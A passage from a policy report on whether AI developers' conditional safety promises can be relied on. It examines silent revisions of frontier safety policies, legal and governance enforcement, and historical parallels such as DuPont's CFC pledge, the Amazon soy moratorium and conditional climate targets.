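Neither group can object to a change it doesn't notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frontier safety policies with the companies' own explanations of what had changed. Across eight revisions that came with an explanation, 64 per cent of the material changes were "silent", meaning that someone who read only the explanation would not have learned that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the company did mention the general kind of commitment, and if these are not counted as silent, the figure is 30 per cent.

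Zhu also traced four revisions by xAI, which explained none of them. Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the main policy. Companies were more likely to leave out a change that weakened a commitment than one that strengthened it.

One of these changes affected a trigger. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. It then replaced the figure with a reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. A developer can weaken a conditional promise this way without changing what it promises to do.

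Zhu's figures depend on judgments about which changes count as material and which count as announced. Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu, who designed the measure, was the only person who checked it. When two other models coded a sample, they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but they also found that most changes were weakenings.

### Who can change a promise, and how quickly

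Anthropic's board can amend the Responsible Scaling Policy without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent, and outsiders may not learn of a change until the day it takes effect. Anthropic might also avoid an inconvenient commitment without amending the policy, because its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

OpenAI can apparently change its Charter without notice. Google DeepMind says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to its framework. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a policy file with a different text under the same web address or version label. In two cases, the changes were material.

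Short notice does more harm to a conditional promise than to a unilateral one. Suppose three developers have each stopped training because the other two have. If one can withdraw overnight, the others may find out only after it has resumed. A six-month notice period, during which the withdrawing developer remained bound, would give the others time to respond or persuade it to stay. Anthropic's matching clause has no such period.

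### Boards, trusts and corporate purpose

Directors could insist on keeping a promise that executives want to drop. The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to Not For Private Gain. If the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could in principle intervene. They are entitled to meet senior executives at least once a quarter.

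These powers mostly concern models that OpenAI is building or releasing now. The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety issues might also cover a decision to stop alongside rivals. But Not For Private Gain points out that the duty doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. A promise to support a treaty could therefore fall outside it.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to supervise. At an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can take action if the directors neglect its public purpose, and shareholders may have the most to lose from a pause. The Trust gives Anthropic some independent oversight. It approves some Risk Reports, can demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers, but it has no comparable power to enforce the matching clause.

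A company's stated purpose is usually too vague to settle whether it should stop. OpenAI's, for example, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks this will make it harder to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety, while OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. The old wording might not have helped much in a race, because directors could have argued that continuing was safer than leaving the lead to a careless rival.

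### Laws against misleading customers and investors

American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told customers that it encrypted its model weights, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could act. A promise about future conduct is harder to enforce because a company may sincerely change its mind. The authorities would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it misled customers about something that affected their decisions. Anthropic has partly protected itself by calling its policy a "living document" that it will continually update.

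Securities law is similarly limited. It bars a listed company from misleading investors about important facts, which could include whether the company follows its own safety policy. American law gives companies some protection for statements about their plans if they include adequate warnings, but this doesn't apply to an initial public offering. Anthropic's statements in its prospectus therefore carry more legal risk than those in a later report.

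Securities law exists to protect investors, who can usually recover money only if the share price has fallen. If a company abandoned an expensive pause, its shares might well rise. Investors would then have no loss to claim, although the public might be in more danger.

### Laws that require safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

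A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it can weaken a commitment before explaining why. Zhu found that 60 per cent of material changes were silent in three revisions made before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in five made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made matters worse, but they give no sign yet that it solved the problem.

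California could probably use SB 53 to enforce a promise of joint action if the developer put it in the framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic makes its promises about competitors in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and addresses additional legal requirements in separate documents. California might therefore be unable to fine it for breaking the matching clause. Fines can even discourage such promises, since they give a company a reason to keep ambitious commitments out of any document the state can enforce.

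New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, requires large developers to publish and follow safety protocols.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which is far more likely to influence a decision than California's $1 million.

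All three laws concern a developer's safeguards for its own models, and none requires it to stop because its rivals have stopped. The laws help indirectly, because published frameworks give developers some of the evidence they need about one another to apply a matching clause.

### How companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions for each of 16 companies. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed roughly three quarters of the time, and resolved disagreements with their co-authors. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the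 end of 2024.

OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 per cent and Apple, which had joined late, 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The results on cooperation are the most relevant to joint action. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

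A low score might mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. Some high scores are generous, because companies that made no audio or visual models got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much the promises changed what companies did, since every company reported its models' capabilities and would have wanted to advertise them anyway.

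Companies did no better at keeping their Seoul commitments. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the 16 original signatories when their deadline arrived in February 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. In the newest broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

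| Assessment | What it graded | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments, to December 2024 | Average 53 per cent, from 13 to 83 |
| The Midas Project | Whether companies had done what they promised at Seoul, as of February 2025 | None above B-, and six of 16 failed |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The text of twelve policies, in 2025 | Median 18 per cent, from 8 to 34 |
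| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices in general, to June 2026 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, and three failed |

These scores aren't comparable with one another, and a strict written policy doesn't prove careful conduct. The institute's index also has its own limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, that several of the experts share its concerns, and that only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral, which failed, complained that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. The evidence also predates the pauses of August and September.

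According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some had made their restraint depend on competitors. This is the index's most important finding for conditional promises, and it doesn't depend much on the grading. The companies with the most capable models loosened their most demanding promise before it forced any of them to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause work later in the summer, but in response to incidents, not because they had promised to.

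According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), part of the explanation is that developers define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. A company that does all of this rarely has to break a promise openly.

### Public support for regulation and political spending

Outsiders might judge a promise to support regulation by how a company lobbies. American lobbyists must disclose how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. A developer could therefore report spending heavily on lobbying over AI safety bills without disclosing that all the money went to opposing them.

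The Future of Life Institute found that public messaging from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' positions on legislation or their commercial conduct. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. The institute wants strict regulation, so it may be quick to treat opposition to a particular bill as bad faith.

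Election spending shows more clearly who supports AI regulation and who opposes it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law, and announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. On the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting in a personal capacity. It later opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

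Leading the Future wants one national framework instead of separate state laws, and OpenAI's leaders have also called for federal rules. That position is consistent with supporting regulation if the federal law is strict, but not if it mainly stops states from passing strict laws. Anthropic's spending fits its public statements better, although a $20 million donation is small for a company of its size and went to a group working on American policy, not on negotiations between governments.

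A promise to support joint limits would be easier to check if the developer named the provisions it wanted and published its position on every relevant bill. The developer would also have to count the work of trade associations and political groups it funds as its own, because otherwise it could support a law in public and pay others to defeat it.

### Making a promise harder to drop

Developers could sign a contract with a minimum participation clause, under which it would bind them only if, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all joined. A court could then award damages against a company that broke the contract or order the company to stop. Competition law is the most obvious obstacle. Another is that a lawsuit can last for years while a training run lasts for months, so the parties would need an arbitrator who could act within days. The parties might also all want to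 race again and agree to cancel the contract. To prevent this, they could give an independent body the right to enforce the contract and to veto changes.

Each developer could also pay a deposit that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Suppose a secret breach is worth $1 billion to a company and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it. The deposit would have to exceed $5 billion for the expected loss to be larger than the gain. A fine of $1 million would cost the company only $200,000 on average. However, a $5 billion deposit would cost even an honest developer $250 million on average if inspectors wrongly accused it 5 per cent of the time. The forfeited money should go to a neutral fund, because rivals that stood to receive it would have a reason to make accusations.

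An independent panel could decide whether the trigger had occurred. Anthropic might be able to adapt its existing rules for outside reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company and must be approved by the Trust. At present they only comment on Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic could let them decide whether a model is highly capable and whether its competitors are careful, and promise to accept their decision. The panel could make a serious mistake, either by finding that the trigger had occurred when it hadn't or by missing it when it had, and it would need confidential information from rivals that had not agreed to take part. But Anthropic could appoint the panel without any agreement with competitors, which would carry much less risk under competition law than a joint contract.

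A developer could also make its promise harder to amend. OpenAI could write its promise to assist another project into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent and six months' notice before changing the matching clause. But such rules would also make a badly written promise harder to correct, which matters because Anthropic has already had to revise its definition of a highly capable model twice in five months.

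Legislation can bind developers that would not make a commitment voluntarily. A modest law could follow Zhu's proposal and require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. A stronger law could let developers register a conditional promise with a regulator, which would enforce it and allow withdrawal only after a notice period. The most demanding law would impose a limit on all developers in the country once other named countries had adopted the same limit. Such a law would not depend on any company's goodwill, but a later legislature could repeal it, and the companies it restrained could lobby for repeal.

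## How companies' conditional promises have worked

Companies in other industries made conditional promises long before AI developers did. DuPont, an American chemical company, made one of the best documented, promising to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if they proved harmful. Thirteen years later, six months after governments signed a treaty, DuPont announced that it would stop.

### DuPont's promise of 1975

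CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, which made them well suited to refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

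DuPont responded with an advertisement in the New York Times on 30 June 1975. It said the company was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some of these chemicals endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a case study by campaigners, quotes both the advertisement and a trade magazine of 16 July in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone depletion theory "a load of rubbish".

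DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed harm. It didn't make this promise depend on other producers, but it set no deadline and named nobody else to judge whether the evidence was reputable. Two weeks earlier, the consumer-goods company SC Johnson had removed CFC propellants from its production lines without waiting for the science to be settled.

DuPont meanwhile asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. It warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. But other large customers followed SC Johnson in dropping CFCs without waiting, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the United States ended the use of CFCs in aerosols, while European producers kept selling them for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American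 manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because the United States acted alone.

The condition for DuPont's promise then seemed less likely to be met. In 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes. Any promise that depends on future evidence has this weakness, because a company that thinks the condition is unlikely to be met has little reason to prepare, and will find the promise harder to keep if the evidence changes.

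### Backing a treaty in 1986

In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused the loss. The following June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior management agreed that production should not rise further.

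An industry coalition of about 500 CFC producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986. DuPont, a leading member, then announced its own change of position in a statement dated 26 September. The company wrote that it still saw no immediate hazard but thought it prudent to limit worldwide emissions. It supported a protocol to the United Nations' existing ozone convention because "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that substitutes could be available in volume within about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

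This was a promise to support multilateral action, but DuPont meant a cap on growth rather than a cut. It wanted any move to substitutes to take 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten. When governments agreed on deep cuts a year later, a DuPont spokeswoman called them unnecessary, the Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. DuPont still supported the final treaty, which it preferred to stricter American rules.

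European CFC producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit on global production, but only if it left room for growth. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in his testimony *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the European producers' executives often served on official delegations. He recalled that his team once came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

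### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its parties had to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten more years.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) contains a minimum participation clause with two conditions. At least eleven states or regional organisations had to ratify the Protocol, and they had to account for at least two thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986. The Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if both conditions had been met by then, or otherwise 90 days after they were met.

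The second test prevented eleven small countries from binding themselves while the large consumers stayed out. It also gave those consumers a lot of power. The United States made about 30 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1985. If it consumed a similar share, the Protocol could have taken effect without it only if almost every other significant consumer joined. The parties met both tests in time.

A participation clause gets an agreement started but does nothing to stop outsiders from free-riding afterwards. For that, the Protocol relied on trade:

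- Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year.
- They would later ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and consider banning products made with them.
- From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export CFCs to non-parties. Other parties could, but had to count those exports as their own consumption.
- Parties agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies for them.

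An outsider would therefore lose customers and suppliers as more countries joined. In the earlier example of five developers, a developer was always 0.6 better off staying out than joining, so a penalty larger than 0.6 for staying out would have made joining worthwhile.

UNEP's *Article 4*, which reproduces these rules, includes an exception for countries that restrained CFCs without joining. Parties could continue to import from such a country if they determined that it fully complied with the limits and it had submitted data to prove it.

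The parties could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could then impose deeper cuts on everyone.

In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), Edward Parson credits much of the Montreal Protocol's later success to its technology panel. Before the treaty, nobody could refute the industry's claim that big cuts were impractical. Two studies in 1979 had concluded that the United States could reduce its CFC use by at most 25 or 50 per cent at any price. Once companies faced a 50 per cent cut, they sent their best engineers to the panel, which met under antitrust protection. The panel repeatedly found that larger and faster reductions were possible than people had thought, and its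 estimates were usually accurate or slightly cautious. Its organisers chose experts with competing interests so that they would challenge one another's claims, and initially excluded CFC producers because negotiators didn't trust them.

### Three weeks in March 1988

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenged DuPont to keep its old pledge. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March, repeating the pledge but writing that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

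On 15 March, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone over populated parts of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Existing models had not predicted such losses so soon. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

DuPont at first described its CFC phase-out as a goal and gave no end date. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that company officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC business, later committed DuPont to finishing by the turn of the century and urged all countries to ratify the Protocol, according to a summary of his article *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont encouraged the EPA to move faster in 1991, and President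 George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would stop by the end of 1995. DuPont would therefore have had to stop before its own deadline even if it had promised nothing.

### What changed DuPont's mind

New evidence best explains the timing of DuPont's decision in March 1988. Nothing comparable changed in the law, the treaty or the prospects for substitutes in the three weeks between the company's refusal and its reversal. The senators' letter had embarrassed DuPont, but the company had already answered it with a refusal. Officials denied that the letter affected the decision, although they visited senators that day and left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

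DuPont may have known more than Heckert's refusal suggests. McFarland was the only industry member of the scientific panel, so on 4 March he presumably had some idea of its findings, though he may not have been free to share them.

The evidence explains much less about the change in 1986. Benedick testified that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss outside the polar regions, and that most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. DuPont's modelling gave it a reason to limit growth, but that reason would not have met the "reputable evidence" test the company had applied for a decade.

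Fear of American regulation explains that change better. DuPont had already seen European rivals gain from the aerosol ban. Then the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA and won a settlement requiring a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to stop using CFCs. NRDC is describing its own victory, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that Steed and the coalition's director thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

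Selling substitutes made international limits attractive to DuPont as well as tolerable. CFCs had become a poor business, with prices that had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to cost five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. If a substitute sold for five times the price and demand fell by half, revenue would be two and a half times as high. But nobody would buy substitutes while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. The head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market out there", according to Dialogue Earth.

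The opportunity to sell substitutes can't be the whole explanation, because DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s. European producers had the same long-term interest in selling them but still resisted the treaty, in Atochem's case until the end of the negotiations. The main difference was that the European producers faced no comparable threat of regulation at home. The comparison is rough, since DuPont also had a larger market share and a stronger research record, but it suggests that the threat mattered at least as much as the opportunity.

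The treaty came too late to explain DuPont's shift in 1986, but it made the company's 1988 promise much easier to keep, because DuPont knew that its main rivals would also have to cut production. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont committed more than $30 million to finding alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Producers also shared the toxicity testing of new chemicals while competing to sell them.

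DuPont said that science alone drove its decision, and one executive testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision in March 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical because the company had worked out the commercial case two years earlier. Both accounts could be accurate if the executives didn't need to discuss the money because they already knew the company could afford to stop.

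DuPont called for regulation of CFCs but couldn't control the regulation that followed, and it profited less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying DuPont's replacement for CFCs, Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, and regulators restricted some of the substitutes.

### Oil companies that asked for a carbon price

A company risks little by promising to support a law it doesn't expect to pass. In 2015, before the Paris climate conference, the heads of six European oil and gas companies (BG Group, BP, Eni, Shell, Statoil and Total) wrote to the United Nations' climate chief and the French foreign minister. They asked governments to put a price on carbon emissions where none existed and eventually to connect their national systems. The American companies ExxonMobil and Chevron didn't sign.

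The request made commercial sense because the signatories sold a lot of natural gas. Gas emits less carbon than coal when burned, so a carbon price could win them customers from coal. Their position resembled DuPont's in this respect. But the signatories named no minimum price and did not promise to support any particular bill.

In 2018, Washington State voters considered a fee of $15 per tonne of carbon that would rise each year. BP spent about $13 million to defeat it. The company said that it still supported carbon pricing but that this measure was badly designed and exempted some large emitters. The measure did contain exemptions, so the objection may have been sincere. But voters could not have predicted from BP's general support for carbon pricing that it would oppose this measure.

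InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, estimated in *Big Oil's Real Agenda on Climate Change* (2019) that BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total together spent nearly $200 million a year on lobbying to delay, control or block climate policy. The total is uncertain, and some of the companies disputed the report's findings. The report also documents cases in which companies supported climate action in public while they or their trade associations fought particular rules.

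ExxonMobil had publicly favoured a carbon tax since 2009. In 2021, Unearthed, the investigative unit of Greenpeace UK, secretly recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, who thought he was speaking to a recruiter. McCoy said a carbon tax wasn't going to happen and that supporting one "gives us a talking point".

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned and apologised for the remarks, and said they did not represent the company's position. He reaffirmed its commitment to carbon pricing. McCoy also apologised. Soon afterwards, the Climate Leadership Council, a group that promotes a carbon tax, suspended ExxonMobil, one of its founding members.

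One lobbyist's remarks in what he thought was a job interview don't prove what his employer intended, but they show why support for a law is weak evidence of commitment while the law has no chance of passing. A company that is sure it will never have to pay a carbon tax can promise to support one as easily as a company that sincerely wants it. The difference appears only when legislators propose a specific tax. Similarly, AI developers' positions on specific bills are stronger evidence of commitment than their general support for regulation.

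### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006, Greenpeace linked soy from newly cleared Amazon forest to European supermarkets and fast-food chains. Under pressure from these customers, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed within months not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July of that year. They later moved the cut-off date to 2008 to match Brazil's forest law. The traders repeatedly renewed the moratorium and made it indefinite in 2016.

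The soy traders acted together, so none lost suppliers to another by refusing soy grown on cleared forest land. Satellites could show where farmers had cleared forest and planted soy, and environmental groups helped supervise the results. A trader that cheated risked losing customers in Europe.

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that almost 30 per cent of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014, the share was about 1 per cent. The drop doesn't prove that the moratorium saved the forest, because Brazil was also enforcing its laws more strictly. Farmers could also still clear forest for cattle while planting soy on older pasture.

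In 2020, Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*. They compared land suitable for soy with other land, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after the agreement. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016, give or take 9,000. Even the low estimate of about 9,000 square kilometres is a large effect for a voluntary agreement among companies.

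Farmers complained that the traders were punishing them for land clearing that Brazilian law allowed. In August 2025, investigators at Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the traders as a possible cartel and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. Months of legal disputes followed. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, also passed a law denying tax benefits to companies that applied stricter environmental standards than the law required. Soon after that provision took effect in January 2026, the traders' association, ABIOVE, announced that it was withdrawing from the moratorium.

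The agreement had lasted almost twenty years. Its main members left when the state began charging them for keeping it, even though satellites could still detect new clearing.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Membership later rose above 140. Each bank set its own targets, and the alliance could do little to a bank that missed them.

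Republican politicians in the United States accused members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance of conspiring to cut off fossil fuel companies, and several states opened investigations. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed by early January. Large Canadian and Japanese banks also left. In April 2025, the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on global warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

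The first departures made later ones easier, because each remaining bank had fewer partners and attracted more political attention. The alliance had no notice period to slow departures, and a bank lost little by leaving. Many banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets. They may do so, but this is harder to check without a common framework.

The alliance did not clearly change lending while it lasted. *Business as usual*, a 2024 working paper by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, examined banks' loans to European companies. It found that banks with net-zero commitments did not reduce lending to high-emission sectors more than other banks did, or increase their financing of renewable energy. Many of the banks' targets were still years away, so the study can't rule out later effects. But a bank could join the alliance and make almost the same loans as before, whereas traders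 in the soy moratorium had to refuse a particular crop immediately.

### Why some companies kept their promises

The companies' sincerity was not the main difference between the promises. DuPont fought regulation for years and then stopped making CFCs. The soy traders acted under customer pressure but did more for forests than many companies with grander environmental goals.

Promises worked better when outsiders could see what the company had to do. An independent panel could show that ozone was falling, and satellites could show which fields used to be forest. Companies that promised to support carbon pricing in general, or to align a loan portfolio with a distant goal, could much more easily claim to be keeping their word.

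The companies that kept their promises could also afford to, because DuPont had substitutes for CFCs to sell and the soy traders could buy from land that farmers had cleared years earlier. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model, although it could earn more from its existing models while it waited. So it would probably need stronger outside pressure than DuPont did to keep a promise to slow down.

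Above all, companies needed some assurance that restraint would not lose them business to rivals. The Montreal Protocol provided this by law, and the soy moratorium provided it while nearly all the large traders took part. Governments could also remove that assurance. A Brazilian state made the moratorium expensive to keep, and American politicians did much the same to the banks. A joint promise among AI developers could fail in the same way if a government that wanted faster progress penalised the companies that kept it.

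## How states' conditional promises have worked

Unlike companies, governments can sign treaties, pass laws and impose sanctions on one another. Their conditional promises have still run into problems that AI developers would recognise. Some governments couldn't agree on whether others had done enough, and some had no way of finding out.

### Europe's offer before Copenhagen

In March 2007, the EU's leaders agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to cut emissions by 30 per cent as part of a global agreement for the period after 2012. This offer was conditional on other developed countries committing to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributing adequately, according to records of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2007).

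The EU had made a similar promise before. In 1990, its ministers agreed to stabilise carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, on the assumption that other leading countries would do the same, according to IEEP's *Overview of Climate change* (2022). American emissions rose by more than a tenth over the decade. The EU roughly kept its promise anyway, largely because Britain switched from coal to gas and East German heavy industry collapsed.

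At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty, and each country set its own pledge. Because the EU had never defined "comparable", each side could choose a base year that made its own effort look better. The United States offered to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels, which was only about 4 per cent below 1990 levels. The EU's pledge was 20 per cent below 1990 levels, but only about 14 per cent below 2005 levels. The EU's cut was therefore larger when measured from 1990, and the American cut was larger when measured from 2005.

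The EU itself decided whether others had done enough for it to adopt its larger target for 2020, a 30 per cent cut. In March 2010, its leaders kept that target as a "conditional offer", in the words of a memo from the European Commission (2010). If others met the conditions, the EU was committed "to take a decision to move to a 30% reduction", which is slightly weaker than a commitment to make the cut. In May 2010, the Commission concluded that the conditions were clearly not met, and the EU never took that decision. NRDC's *Europe takes first step towards Paris agreement* notes that the target for 2020 was still 20 per cent when leaders agreed in 2014 on a 40 per cent cut for 2030.

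By then the larger cut, of 30 per cent, had become much cheaper. Because of the recession, EU emissions in 2009 were already about 17 per cent below 1990 levels. The Commission estimated that a 20 per cent cut would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from an earlier estimate of €70 billion, and that a 30 per cent cut would cost €81 billion. In 2010, ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued that the EU should move to 30 per cent regardless of what others did. Poland, which relied heavily on coal, resisted higher targets. Opponents also argued that the EU would lose a bargaining chip. A conditional offer can discourage voluntary action in this way, because a government that makes the cut unconditionally can no longer offer it in exchange for commitments from others.

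In 2020, emissions from the EU's 27 current members were about 31 per cent below 1990 levels. The pandemic accounts for some of that drop, as the figure for 2019 was 24 per cent. The EU had reached the cut it once offered in exchange for a global deal, although it never got that deal or committed to the cut.

### Australia's tiered offer

In 2009, Australia's government promised unconditionally to cut emissions to 5 per cent below 2000 levels by 2020. It would go up to 15 per cent if major developing economies agreed to restrain their emissions substantially and advanced economies made commitments comparable to Australia's. It would go to 25 per cent if the world agreed on a deal ambitious enough to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million.

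These conditions were more specific than the EU's, and Australia had an independent body, the Climate Change Authority, to assess them. Its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) found that other countries had done enough for Australia to go beyond 5 per cent. It was unclear whether they had met the conditions for 15 per cent, and they had not met those for 25 per cent. The Authority recommended 15 per cent, plus credit carried over from an earlier period in which Australia had beaten its target, for a total of 19 per cent.

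Australia's government kept the target at 5 per cent. The Climate Change Authority noted that the government had told other countries it would announce by 30 April 2014 whether it would do more. But nothing obliged the government to accept the Authority's finding, and a different party had come to power since the offer. Shankleman reports in *Australian government declares it has met carbon targets five years early* that the environment minister later announced that Australia had already exceeded the 5 per cent goal, although most forecasts suggested that its emissions had increased.

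Unlike the EU, Australia had an outside body apply its published conditions and reach a fairly precise answer about whether they had been met. But the answer was only advice, and the government didn't want to make the larger emissions cut.

### Conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution, and updates it every five years. Many developing countries set two targets, one they promise to meet regardless and a more ambitious one that depends on outside help, usually money, technology or training. The EU's offer to do more depended instead on other countries also cutting their emissions.

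Two sets of estimates, published in 2026, suggest how much the conditional targets add:

| Estimate of the fall in global emissions from 2019 to 2035 | Unconditional targets only | With conditional targets |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate secretariat, October 2026 | 6 per cent | 9 per cent |
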